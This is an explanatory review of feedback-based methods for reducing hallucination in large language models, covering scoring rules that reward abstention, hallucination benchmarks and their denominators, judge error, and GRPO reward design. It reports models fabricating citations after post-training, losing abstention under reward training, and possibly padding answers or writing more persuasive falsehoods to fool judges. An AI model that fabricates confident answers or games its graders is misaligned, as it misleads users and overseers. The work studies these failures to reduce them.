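# Feedback-based mitigation of hallucination in large language models

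## What counts as a fabricated answer, and where feedback can act

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text by predicting what comes next. Their false statements read as fluently as their true ones. A hallucination, or fabricated answer, is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Feedback-based methods try to reduce hallucinations by scoring or critiquing the truth or uncertainty of an output, then using the result to change the model or the output.

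In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

### Kinds of error, and a quarrel over the word

The birthday is an error about the world, and catching such an error requires outside evidence, such as a record of the date, or some sign of the model's own uncertainty. When the user supplies a document, such as a contract to summarise, the summary may contradict it (60 days' notice where the contract has 30) or add a cancellation fee that the contract doesn't mention. Even if the fee is real, the contract doesn't support it. A checker can catch both errors by reading the contract.

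Technical papers often call contradictions of a source "intrinsic" hallucinations and unverifiable additions "extrinsic" ones, but usage varies. Kalai and colleagues use "intrinsic" for answers that contradict the user's prompt, as when models miscount the Ds in DEEPSEEK, and "extrinsic" for answers that contradict the training data or external reality.

Researchers also dispute the word "hallucination", partly because it suggests perception in a program that perceives nothing. Many prefer "fabrication", and others prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for filling gaps in memory with false stories, without intending to deceive. Kalai and colleagues compare the behaviour to a student guessing in an exam.

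The disagreement over definitions has practical consequences. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 wanted to separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had done so in their own work. When Kim and colleagues re-ran 14 published methods, the detectors among them flagged replies that already admitted doubt more often than they flagged confident errors. Flagging those replies helps readers less, because "I'm not sure" already warns them.

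Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors by whether rewording the question, without adding hints, ever brings out the right answer. If it does, they call the error a semantic illusion, after the mistake people make when they answer "two" to the question of how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah. Otherwise, they call it a confabulation. About ten rewordings give fairly stable labels, though trying more could still change a confabulation to an illusion, never the reverse. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* instead uses "confabulation" for answers without knowledge behind them, which tend to vary when the same question is repeated. If a model gives the same wrong date however the question is worded, the error is a confabulation by Kim and colleagues' definition, but a detector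 that looks for varying answers would miss it.

### How training produces guesses

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, they run a huge body of text through it and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a high probability to the word that came next. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but nothing in this process labels a sentence true or false. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by showing it examples of good replies. They often add reinforcement learning, in which a scorer gives each of the model's replies a number called a reward and training shifts the weights towards replies that score higher. The scorer may be a program that checks a sum, or a second model, called a reward model, fitted to human raters' choices. Those raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a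 hedged one, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the reward model inherits this preference.

Kalai and colleagues argue that each stage of training contributes to hallucination in a different way. They show that pretraining leads to errors even when the data contains no false sentences.

The proof goes through a different task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any language model can do this: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Now test the sorter on a mix, half of it true statements and half random plausible errors. If the model sorts badly, it must be giving too much probability to false statements or too little to true ones, and either way some of what it generates will be false. The bound is

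error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements among the plausible ones. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability of the statements above the threshold under the model and in its training text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero because, when the gap is large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would lower its prediction loss.

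As a rule of thumb from the theorem, when facts follow no pattern, a base model should hallucinate on at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. National capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the argument in *Nature*, concedes that the rule fits book and article references poorly. Authors publicise their work, so most titles should appear many times in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. The paper suggests that a neural network is simply worse than a database at storing titles.

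The theorem also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A model that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, and neither does a lookup table with a calculator attached that abstains (declines to answer or admits ignorance) on all other questions. Santosh Vempala, one of the theorem's co-authors, says in a talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, that post-training could in principle reduce the hallucination rate to zero. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 result by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. This seems to conflict with Vempala's claim largely because Xu and colleagues define hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, which includes "I don't know".

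Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training because of how they are graded. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, may rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of the paper, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They contribute indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models.

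### A scoring rule that can make "I don't know" the better answer

The remedy they propose is to print the price of a mistake next to the question. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Expanding both sides and cancelling −pt leaves p > t.

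With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. An answer that is 80% likely to be right then has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2, and one that is 60% likely to be right has 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2, which would move this break-even point to two-thirds. The *Nature* version has 3. Setting t to 0 restores ordinary grading, under which a wrong guess loses no points.

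The rule helps only if a model's confidence tracks its accuracy, and stating the stakes does not create that relationship. Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring in the prompt for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. All four models abstained more as the stakes rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they all still scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

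### How well the incentive story holds up

The mathematics of the rule is not in doubt, but it is harder to show that rewards actually produce the fabrications. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, ran a preregistered test of a version of that claim, using 900 questions in law, science and medicine and twelve open models at successive stages of training. Fabrication of citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for citations greatly increased fabrication in post-trained models but not in base models, and the effect of asking differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. A control prompt that only asked for a longer answer did not account for this difference.

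The rise fits the incentive account, but Naboulsi had also predicted that it would concentrate on the questions where the incentive to fabricate is strongest, and it did not. Instruction-following could also explain the rise, since post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, and a model asked for sources supplies them. Naboulsi's verdict on reward as the cause is "possibly, but not proven", pending an experiment that changes the reward during training.

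*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes an experiment on short factual questions that trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by rewarding correct answers and admissions of uncertainty but not errors. The original model rarely abstained, while the retrained one abstained on 55.2% of questions in the PopQA test. Reward can evidently remove guesses, but the experiment doesn't show that reward caused them.

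Abbott argues in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI* that developers train these models to produce fluent language, so nobody should expect them to tell valid statements from invalid ones, any more than a 3D printer can judge whether the object it has printed will work. This is close to Kalai and colleagues' account of pretraining, but it goes too far as a claim about what models can do. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which larger models estimated their own chance of being right reasonably well on multiple-choice and true/false questions. Feedback methods need a signal of this kind or outside evidence.

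The commercial objection is harder to answer. Wei Xing argues in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* that users would quickly abandon a chatbot that replied "I don't know" to even 30% of queries. The retrained Qwen model did so on well over 30% of PopQA questions. One reply is that the threshold t can vary with the stakes, low for a forgotten acronym and high for the load limit of a lift. But users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. In practice the developer has to choose one for them, and a cautious setting may drive customers away.

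### Where feedback can act

Feedback can enter at three points, the first of which is the model's weights. Training on a reward for truthfulness, as in the Qwen experiment, changes every later answer without adding a checking step when the model is used. This training requires access to the weights, and it also builds any flaw in the reward into the model.

Feedback can also act on a draft while the weights stay fixed. A verifier, which is a model or program, checks the text against evidence and sends back comments, and the model rewrites. The rewording test of Kim and colleagues is useful here. A prompt that adds no facts may correct a semantic illusion, because the model could already produce the right answer. A confabulation probably needs outside knowledge or retraining. In their re-evaluation, existing mitigation methods worked far better on illusions than on confabulations.

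The last point where feedback can act is the decision to release an answer. A risk gate scores the draft and blocks it if the score is too high. Kalai and colleagues tried a very simple gate that generates two independent answers, asks the same model whether they agree, and abstains if they do not. With GPT-5 on ordinary SimpleQA questions, their results imply that wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to about 14%. Correct answers also fell, from 49% to 42%.

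### Why fewer false statements may not mean a better model

A drop like that can come from more knowledge, from better selection of which questions to answer, or from declining questions indiscriminately. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 wrong, and three altered versions of it each give 30 wrong answers.

| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Error rate among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
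| Original | 40 | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Plain silence | 20 | 30 | 50 | 60% |
| Better selection | 35 | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| More knowledge | 70 | 30 | 0 | 30% |

The hallucination rate, counted over all questions, halves in all three cases. The silent version skips half the questions at random, so it also loses half its correct answers. The selective version mostly skips questions it would have got wrong. Only the third version can answer questions the original could not. A gate that only blocks drafts cannot do this, but training, or revision against outside evidence, might produce any mixture of the three effects.

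In practice, new abstentions usually replace both wrong and correct answers. In the Qwen experiment on PopQA, the error rate among answered questions fell from 77.7% to 59.8%, so the abstentions disproportionately replaced wrong answers. Overall accuracy also fell, by less than 15% in relative terms, which means the model abstained on some questions it used to get right.

Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, and most of the difference in their error rates can be explained by how often they abstained. The older o4-mini answered 97.4% of the questions and got 76.8% of all questions wrong. GPT-5-mini answered 36.8% and got 20.8% wrong, a difference of 56 points. If o4-mini had skipped questions at random until it answered as few as GPT-5-mini, it would have gotten about 29% wrong, so abstaining more often accounts for about 48 of the 56 points. The other 8 must come from greater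 knowledge or from choosing better which questions to answer. Kalai and colleagues also told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, so they should always guess. GPT-5-mini then got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. The newer model therefore had hardly any more knowledge than the older one on these questions, and most of the remaining 8 points came from choosing better when to answer.

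## How benchmarks count fabricated answers

On SimpleQA, o4-mini's rate of wrong answers is 56 percentage points higher than GPT-5-mini's when measured as a share of all questions. For the same answers, the gap is 22 points (79% against 57%) as a share of the questions each model attempted, and 72 points (97% against 25%) as a share of the questions each model either got wrong or declined to answer. Papers and leaderboards use "hallucination rate" for more than one of these figures, so readers need to know the denominator to interpret a reported fall.

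### Short questions

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, uses the last of the three. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, each with one short, exact answer, such as a date or a name. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications and removed the ambiguous ones. Models answer from memory, without tools or documents. Their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer but, unlike the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues, don't specify a penalty for errors.

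A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Writing c, p, i and a for the four counts, the benchmark's measures are

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The middle formula does not include correct answers. A hypothetical model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 36 wrong and abstains on 4 can be compared with two altered versions.

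| Version | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 36 | 4 | 36% | 90% | 24 |
| Knows more | 80 | 18 | 2 | 18% | 90% | 62 |
| Abstains more | 60 | 18 | 22 | 18% | 45% | 42 |

The version that knows more gives half as many wrong answers, but its AA-Omniscience rate stays at 90% because it still guesses nine times out of ten when it doesn't know the answer. Only the version that abstains more has a lower rate. The AA-Omniscience rate therefore measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Estimating how often users will get a false answer requires the rate of wrong answers over all questions.

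The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* misdescribed the hallucination rate as "the share of false responses among all incorrect attempts", which would be 100% for any model. It reported 53% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro. These figures add up to 141% because the 88% applies only to the 47% of questions that the model did not get right, so about 41% of all its replies were wrong.

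Many older mitigation papers instead report scores on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. The questions invite popular misconceptions, for instance about what happens to people who crack their knuckles. The larger models of the time did worse, apparently because they had absorbed more of the misconceptions. TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so they may be in training data. Its truthfulness score also counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model that always gives that answer scores 100% unless the evaluator also scores informativeness. The multiple-choice version has a worse problem. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that a few simple rules about the wording of the options could pick the right one about 80% of the time without using the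 question. A model may therefore improve on that version by learning how the correct options are worded.

### Why the leaderboard has two different leaders

Artificial Analysis publishes the current standings on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page. The firm launched this version in October 2026 after removing questions that no longer distinguished between models, which lowered most models' scores. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the benchmark has 3,000 questions, and each model is asked each question once.

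Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The net score is accuracy minus the share of wrong answers, so the model answers about 12% of questions wrongly, which is over half of the 21% it misses. Its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1, had 67% accuracy and a net score of 43 in Artificial Analysis' standings for the earlier version of the benchmark, where OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with a net score of 44. Claude Fable 5.1's scores imply wrong answers to 24% of all questions and nearly three-quarters of those it missed. The newer model knows more and guesses less, even though its question set should be harder.

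Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Whatever its accuracy, it answers at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly, a third of Fable's share. Fable configurations hold the top three places for accuracy on the Artificial Analysis page, the third at 77%, so Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable.

Which of them is preferable depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, the same amount it adds for a right one. If the penalty is k points instead, a model scores its correct percentage minus k times its wrong percentage, so Fable scores 79 − 12k. A hypothetical cautious model with 60% accuracy and Carbon's 4% rate answers 1.6% of the questions wrongly, so it scores 60 − 1.6k. The two scores are equal when k is about 1.8. At k = 1, Fable leads by 67 to 58. At k = 3, the penalty that corresponds to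 a confidence threshold of 75%, the cautious model leads by 55 to 43.

A model that knows very little can also easily have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate in the current table, at 8%, and is tiny compared with the two models that have lower rates. In the earlier standings, another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero and a net score of zero. As Jackson and colleagues acknowledge, that score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025, but it would now be far from the top.

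A model's hallucination rate can also rise when it answers more questions correctly, which matters to anyone who uses the rate as a target. Suppose Fable correctly answered one more question in every hundred, all of them questions it now declines. Its wrong answers would stay at 12, but the questions it doesn't answer correctly would fall from 21 to 20, so its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. Artificial Analysis' general Intelligence Index (version 5.0.1) gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the complement of the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The extra point of accuracy would therefore add 0.10 to Fable's index score, but the higher hallucination rate would subtract 0.14, for a net loss of about 0.04. The effect is small and depends on Fable missing so few questions, but the net score doesn't have this flaw.

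Some of the questions are public, so developers could train on them and raise their scores without otherwise improving their models. Across 86 models at the launch of v1.1, public and private scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores averaged 0.2 points lower, whereas widespread training on the public questions should have made them higher. One or two models could still have trained on those questions without noticeably changing the average, and a correlation near 1 is not hard to get when models differ as much as these do. For the original version, Jackson and colleagues also picked the public questions so that results on them would match the full set, so some of the agreement there was by design.

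### Long answers, claim by claim

A biography or a medical explanation can contain forty correct claims and three wrong ones, so a single grade for the whole answer loses most of the information. Benchmarks usually split the text into claims and report claim precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports. Sewon Min and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with FActScore, which they built for biographies.

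Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics alone. FActScore first has a language model break the sentence into atomic facts, each carrying one piece of information:

- Marie Curie was born in Warsaw.
- Marie Curie was born in 1867.
- Marie Curie won the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics.
- Marie Curie won that prize alone.

It then retrieves passages from the Wikipedia article about the person and has a model decide whether they support each fact. The last one fails, because Curie shared the prize with Pierre Curie and Henri Becquerel, so the precision is 3/4. The score for a model is the average of this fraction over all the biographies it agreed to write:

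FActScore = average over answered prompts of (supported facts / all facts)

FActScore is calculated only over answered prompts, so it leaves out abstentions. A model that writes only about the people it describes most accurately gets a higher score, and anyone comparing two models has to check how many prompts each of them answered. Very short replies can also score well, since "Marie Curie was a scientist" has perfect precision. FActScore includes an optional penalty for replies with fewer than ten facts, but it doesn't reward additional facts beyond that point.

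The method also works poorly outside biographies. It treats every sentence as a source of facts, so advice and opinions produce "claims" that nobody could verify. A true detail may also count against the model if Wikipedia lacks it. Checking facts one at a time can miss errors in how they fit together. For example, if a biography merges two people with the same name, a source may support each statement individually.

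VeriScore, which Yixiao Song, Yekyung Kim and Mohit Iyyer published in 2024, addresses the first two of these problems. Its extractor reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so that "she won it alone" becomes a claim that makes sense by itself, and it keeps only claims that evidence could confirm or refute. Each claim then becomes a Google query, and a model labels the claim as supported or unsupported on the basis of the search results. If S of a reply's N claims have support, the score combines precision with a rough measure of quantity:

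precision P = S / N

recall R = S / K, but never more than 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

K is the number of claims a typical reply contains, set separately for each kind of question. With K = 30, a reply with 15 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.6. A cautious reply with only 3 claims, all supported, has perfect precision but a recall of 0.1, so it scores 0.18.

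The name "recall" overstates what VeriScore measures, since thirty true but irrelevant claims would earn full marks. Measuring content coverage, the share of the information a question calls for that the answer contains, requires a list of what a good answer should include. This problem is more serious when developers use VeriScore as a training reward, because a model can then learn to pad its answers with irrelevant claims.

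Checking claims against search results introduces its own errors. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) examined SAFE, a widely used checker that works in a similar way. For each claim, a model runs five rounds of search, basing each new query on the results so far, and then decides whether the results support the claim. The search service returns only snippets, so SAFE may mark a true claim as unsupported if the evidence is in a table or footnote further down the page, and it may accept a false claim if a snippet is ambiguous. Fan and colleagues say SAFE works well for facts that an encyclopedia would contain, but models now rarely get those wrong. On LongFact, the set of long-answer questions that SAFE was built for, the GPT-5 family's hallucination rate was already down to about 1% without web access.

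### Answers checked against a document

When the user supplies the document, as in the contract example, the judge only has to compare the answer with the text, without searching. A faithful summary of a false document therefore gets a perfect score.

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding gives a model a long document and a request about it, such as a summary or an explanation of one part. Judge models first disqualify replies that don't properly address the request, because an evasive one-line answer would otherwise pass easily. They then check whether the document supports everything in the remaining replies. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported results for a wider suite that combines Grounding with tests of memory, search and images. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 68.8%, but this is an average across all four parts, so it is a poor measure of how faithfully the model sticks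 to a document. The company also reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on the search part and 35% lower on the memory part. These are relative reductions, so readers can't tell how many answers changed without knowing the starting rates.

Vectara, which sells search and question-answering software, runs a leaderboard based on summaries. Each model summarises the same set of texts, and a classifier trained for the purpose estimates whether each summary is consistent with its source. The leading models' scores on the original texts eventually became too close for the ranking to be very informative, and Vectara replaced both the dataset and the evaluation method. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable. The leaderboard also lists each model's answer rate and average summary length, which help readers interpret the hallucination rate, since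 a model that writes only one safe sentence has few opportunities to make an error.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 is a harder version of the same idea, with 120 private legal tasks in which a model reads a set of case documents and drafts memos, deposition summaries and similar papers. One judge model lists passages that seem to contradict the documents, attribute to them something they don't contain, or make specific claims about the case without any basis in the file. A second judge then reviews each item and upholds it, dismisses it or merges it with another. A task gets no credit if it has even one upheld hallucination that is serious enough to matter. Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, does not check whether the model has cited real case law or described it correctly, so an invented precedent would go undetected.

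The second judge can remove the first judge's false positives but can't add hallucinations it missed, so the final count is probably too low. Abstention can also affect the results. Tasks that the model abandons score zero on the main measure but are left out of the average number of hallucinations per task, so a model that gave up on its hardest cases could look more truthful on that average.

### HalluHard: conversations with citations

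HalluHard tests long answers over several turns of conversation. Fan and colleagues wrote 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text, and a judge opens those sources.

For everything except programming, the judge extracts claims that have both a citation and some content attributed to it, and samples five from each reply. For each claim, it plans a search, reviews the results and decides whether to search again, up to five times. It downloads the promising pages and PDFs in full and keeps at most about 1,500 words from the passages closest to the claim. It then checks whether the cited work exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. If the judge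 can't decide, it passes the claim to a model that can browse the web freely.

Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model describing SimpleQA correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper says the answers should not change over time. Anyone who checked only that the citation was real would have missed the error.

Their results date from February 2026, so the models are a generation or more behind today's. Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it, the lowest of any configuration. GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on had 53.8% and 38.2%. On research questions they separated the two kinds of failure:

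| Model | Cited work wrong, no search | Content unsupported, no search | Cited work wrong, with search | Content unsupported, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated citations of works that don't exist. It did much less to reduce false claims about what real works contain, partly because many papers are PDFs and the models could not open PDFs from the links they found.

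HalluHard counts a true statement with the wrong source as a failure, and a model without web access has to cite from memory. An 84% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 84% of what Claude wrote was false. Counting these as failures fits a definition of hallucination that includes unsupported statements, but it makes HalluHard's figures far higher than those of a test that measures only whether claims are true. The headline number is also the mean of three percentages of claims and one percentage of replies. In programming, where code seldom has citations, the judge marks a whole reply as hallucinated if it contains a single invented package, function or argument.

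Fan and colleagues acknowledge that precision can rise when a model makes fewer and less informative claims, and argue that sampling a fixed number of claims per reply mitigates this. Sampling does stop long replies from dominating the average, but five claims drawn at random from a vague, safe reply are still vague and safe, so the incentive to say less remains. The count also excludes claims without a citation.

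In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn reappeared in later turns. Models seem to build on their own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the requests narrowed from building something to fixing one function. A method tested only on single questions could therefore perform better or worse in a real conversation, depending on the subject.

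Fan and colleagues also ran a side experiment with 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. Models abstained more readily on the invented items and did worse on the obscure ones. A plausible reason is that the training data contains just enough about obscure works to encourage a guess, but nothing about invented ones. Some benchmarks therefore test the easier case, because they measure abstention by asking about things that don't exist.

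### When the judge is wrong

Every rate given so far depends on a judge, usually another language model, whose mistakes affect the score. Some of these mistakes come from the judge's instructions. In the grading prompt that Jackson and colleagues published, "100.2 million" is a correct answer when the reference is "100 million", but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28, because it gives more detail than required. Both rules would be hard to apply consistently. They chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives they tried, but they don't report how closely it agreed.

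Fan and colleagues compared the HalluHard judge with human labels. Two postgraduates spent about ten hours labelling a little over 120 claims from ten replies about research papers. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the content. The HalluHard judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9% of claims, and SAFE agreed on 81.8%. This is decent evidence that reading full texts helps, but it comes from one subject area and very few replies.

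Agreement alone doesn't show which way a judge errs. If 80% of claims in a sample are unsupported, a judge that rejected every claim would agree with the humans 80% of the time without distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones. The F1 score for hallucination detection, a common alternative, combines the share of hallucinations a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, but ignores how many true statements the judge correctly leaves alone. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) tested models on the facts of his own life, which he could check perfectly, and found that the best model judges identified known hallucinations with an F1 of 0.93.

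To correct a benchmark result, one needs two separate numbers: s, the share of wrong answers the judge catches, and q, the share of right answers it clears. If the true share of wrong answers is r, the judge will report

observed rate = s × r + (1 − q) × (1 − r)

The first part is the wrong answers it catches and the second is the right answers it wrongly flags. Collecting the terms in r gives

observed rate = (1 − q) + (s + q − 1) × r

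So when the true rate r changes, the observed rate changes by only s + q − 1 times as much. If a judge catches 85% of wrong answers (s = 0.85) and clears 90% of right ones (q = 0.90), the factor is 0.85 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.75. When the true rate falls from 40% to 30%, the observed rate falls from 40% to only 32.5%. The observed rate is exactly right at 40% because the missed errors and false alarms cancel out, so an accurate estimate of the rate doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of the change.

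If s and q are the same for both systems, the judge's errors make the improvement look smaller but can't create a false one or reverse its direction, unless the judge is worse than chance. Dividing the observed fall by 0.75 recovers the true fall. However, s and q are estimated from a hand-labelled sample, and with as few as 120 claims, the uncertainty in those estimates widens the confidence interval around the corrected figure.

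A single correction factor can't fix the comparison when the judge's error rates differ between the systems. Suppose a new training method leaves the true rate at 40% but teaches the model to write false answers more persuasively, so the judge catches 70% of them instead of 85%. The observed rate drops from 40% to 34%, and the method appears to have removed 6 points of hallucination when it removed none. If the method instead cuts the true rate from 40% to 30%, but its longer answers lead the judge to clear only 80% of the right ones, the observed rate drops only from 40% to 39.5%, which hides nearly all of the improvement.

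Fan and colleagues left the web-search version of Gemini out of HalluHard because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned. If they had included it, the judge would have had trouble confirming even its correct claims, and it would have scored worse for a reason unrelated to whether its claims were true. A judge may also favour models from its own family. Artificial Analysis found minimal bias of this kind in the panel that grades the quality of its legal tasks, but it still averages three judges from different developers. In research on feedback, the most obvious danger is a judge that resembles the verifier used in training, because the model may have learned to make the errors that both miss. The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from each system, without knowing which system wrote them, and to estimate s and q separately for each system.

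## Rewarding a model for admitting that it does not know

Short factual questions are the easiest setting for training against hallucination, because a verifier can compare each answer with a known correct one. Most recent work on these questions uses GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek published in 2024. GRPO can make a model abstain more often or stop abstaining altogether, depending on the reward for "I don't know".

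### From a group of answers to an update

For each training question, GRPO works in four steps:

1. The current model generates a group of answers, often eight, with enough randomness that they can differ.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's mean.
4. It shifts the weights so that answers above the mean become more likely and answers below it less likely.

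Step 3 produces a number called the advantage. For answer i in a group of G answers, it is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

where r_i is the answer's reward and std is the standard deviation. Clipping limits how far one update can move an answer's probability, and a KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

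*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with a group of two responses, an abstention and a wrong answer. A right-or-wrong reward gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. Both responses get −1, which is also the group's mean reward, so neither becomes more or less likely. A three-valued reward gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The mean is then −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstention has an advantage of +1 and the wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

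Adding a correct answer to the group lowers the advantage of abstaining under the right-or-wrong reward. The wrong answer and "I don't know" each receive −1 and the correct answer receives +1, so "I don't know" falls as far below the mean as the wrong answer does. An abstention can never have a positive advantage under this reward, so training can only leave its probability unchanged or lower it.

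### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured this effect in four small open models. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, using an older algorithm related to GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. After training, it declined 8%, although its instructions were to say "I don't know" when it didn't know. The rates for the other models fell similarly.

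In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in models that other groups had trained. They followed Tülu 3, an open model with published checkpoints, through its post-training. Abstention on questions that called for it mostly improved during the early stages, then fell after reinforcement learning on maths and instruction-following. Their better-known result is that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from. This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, because the developers fine-tuned both models on reasoning text from other models instead of applying reinforcement learning directly.

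The cleanest evidence comes from experiments that change only the reward. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, Llama 3.1 8B initially abstained on 7.7% of questions in a test with web pages supplied. After training with the right-or-wrong reward, it abstained on 0.2%. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B with a similar reward on NaturalQuestions, a set of real Google queries, and its abstentions fell from 32.5% to zero. In both cases, the three-valued reward raised abstention instead. Naboulsi wanted an experiment that changes the reward during training before blaming reward for fake citations. These experiments make that change and show that the reward is clearly a cause of guessing.

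A reward with only two values can still preserve a model's abstentions if it doesn't count "I don't know" as an error. The Qwen3-8B experiment on PopQA used this kind of reward, which also applies to long answers.

Shi and colleagues instead replaced 10% of the training set with maths problems that another model, o3-mini, had made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a necessary number. The reward for these problems was 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for any other answer. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 85% of the unanswerable word problems, but its accuracy on ordinary grade-school problems fell from 90% to 85%. The losses on other maths tests were mostly 5 points or less, but reached 10 for one model.

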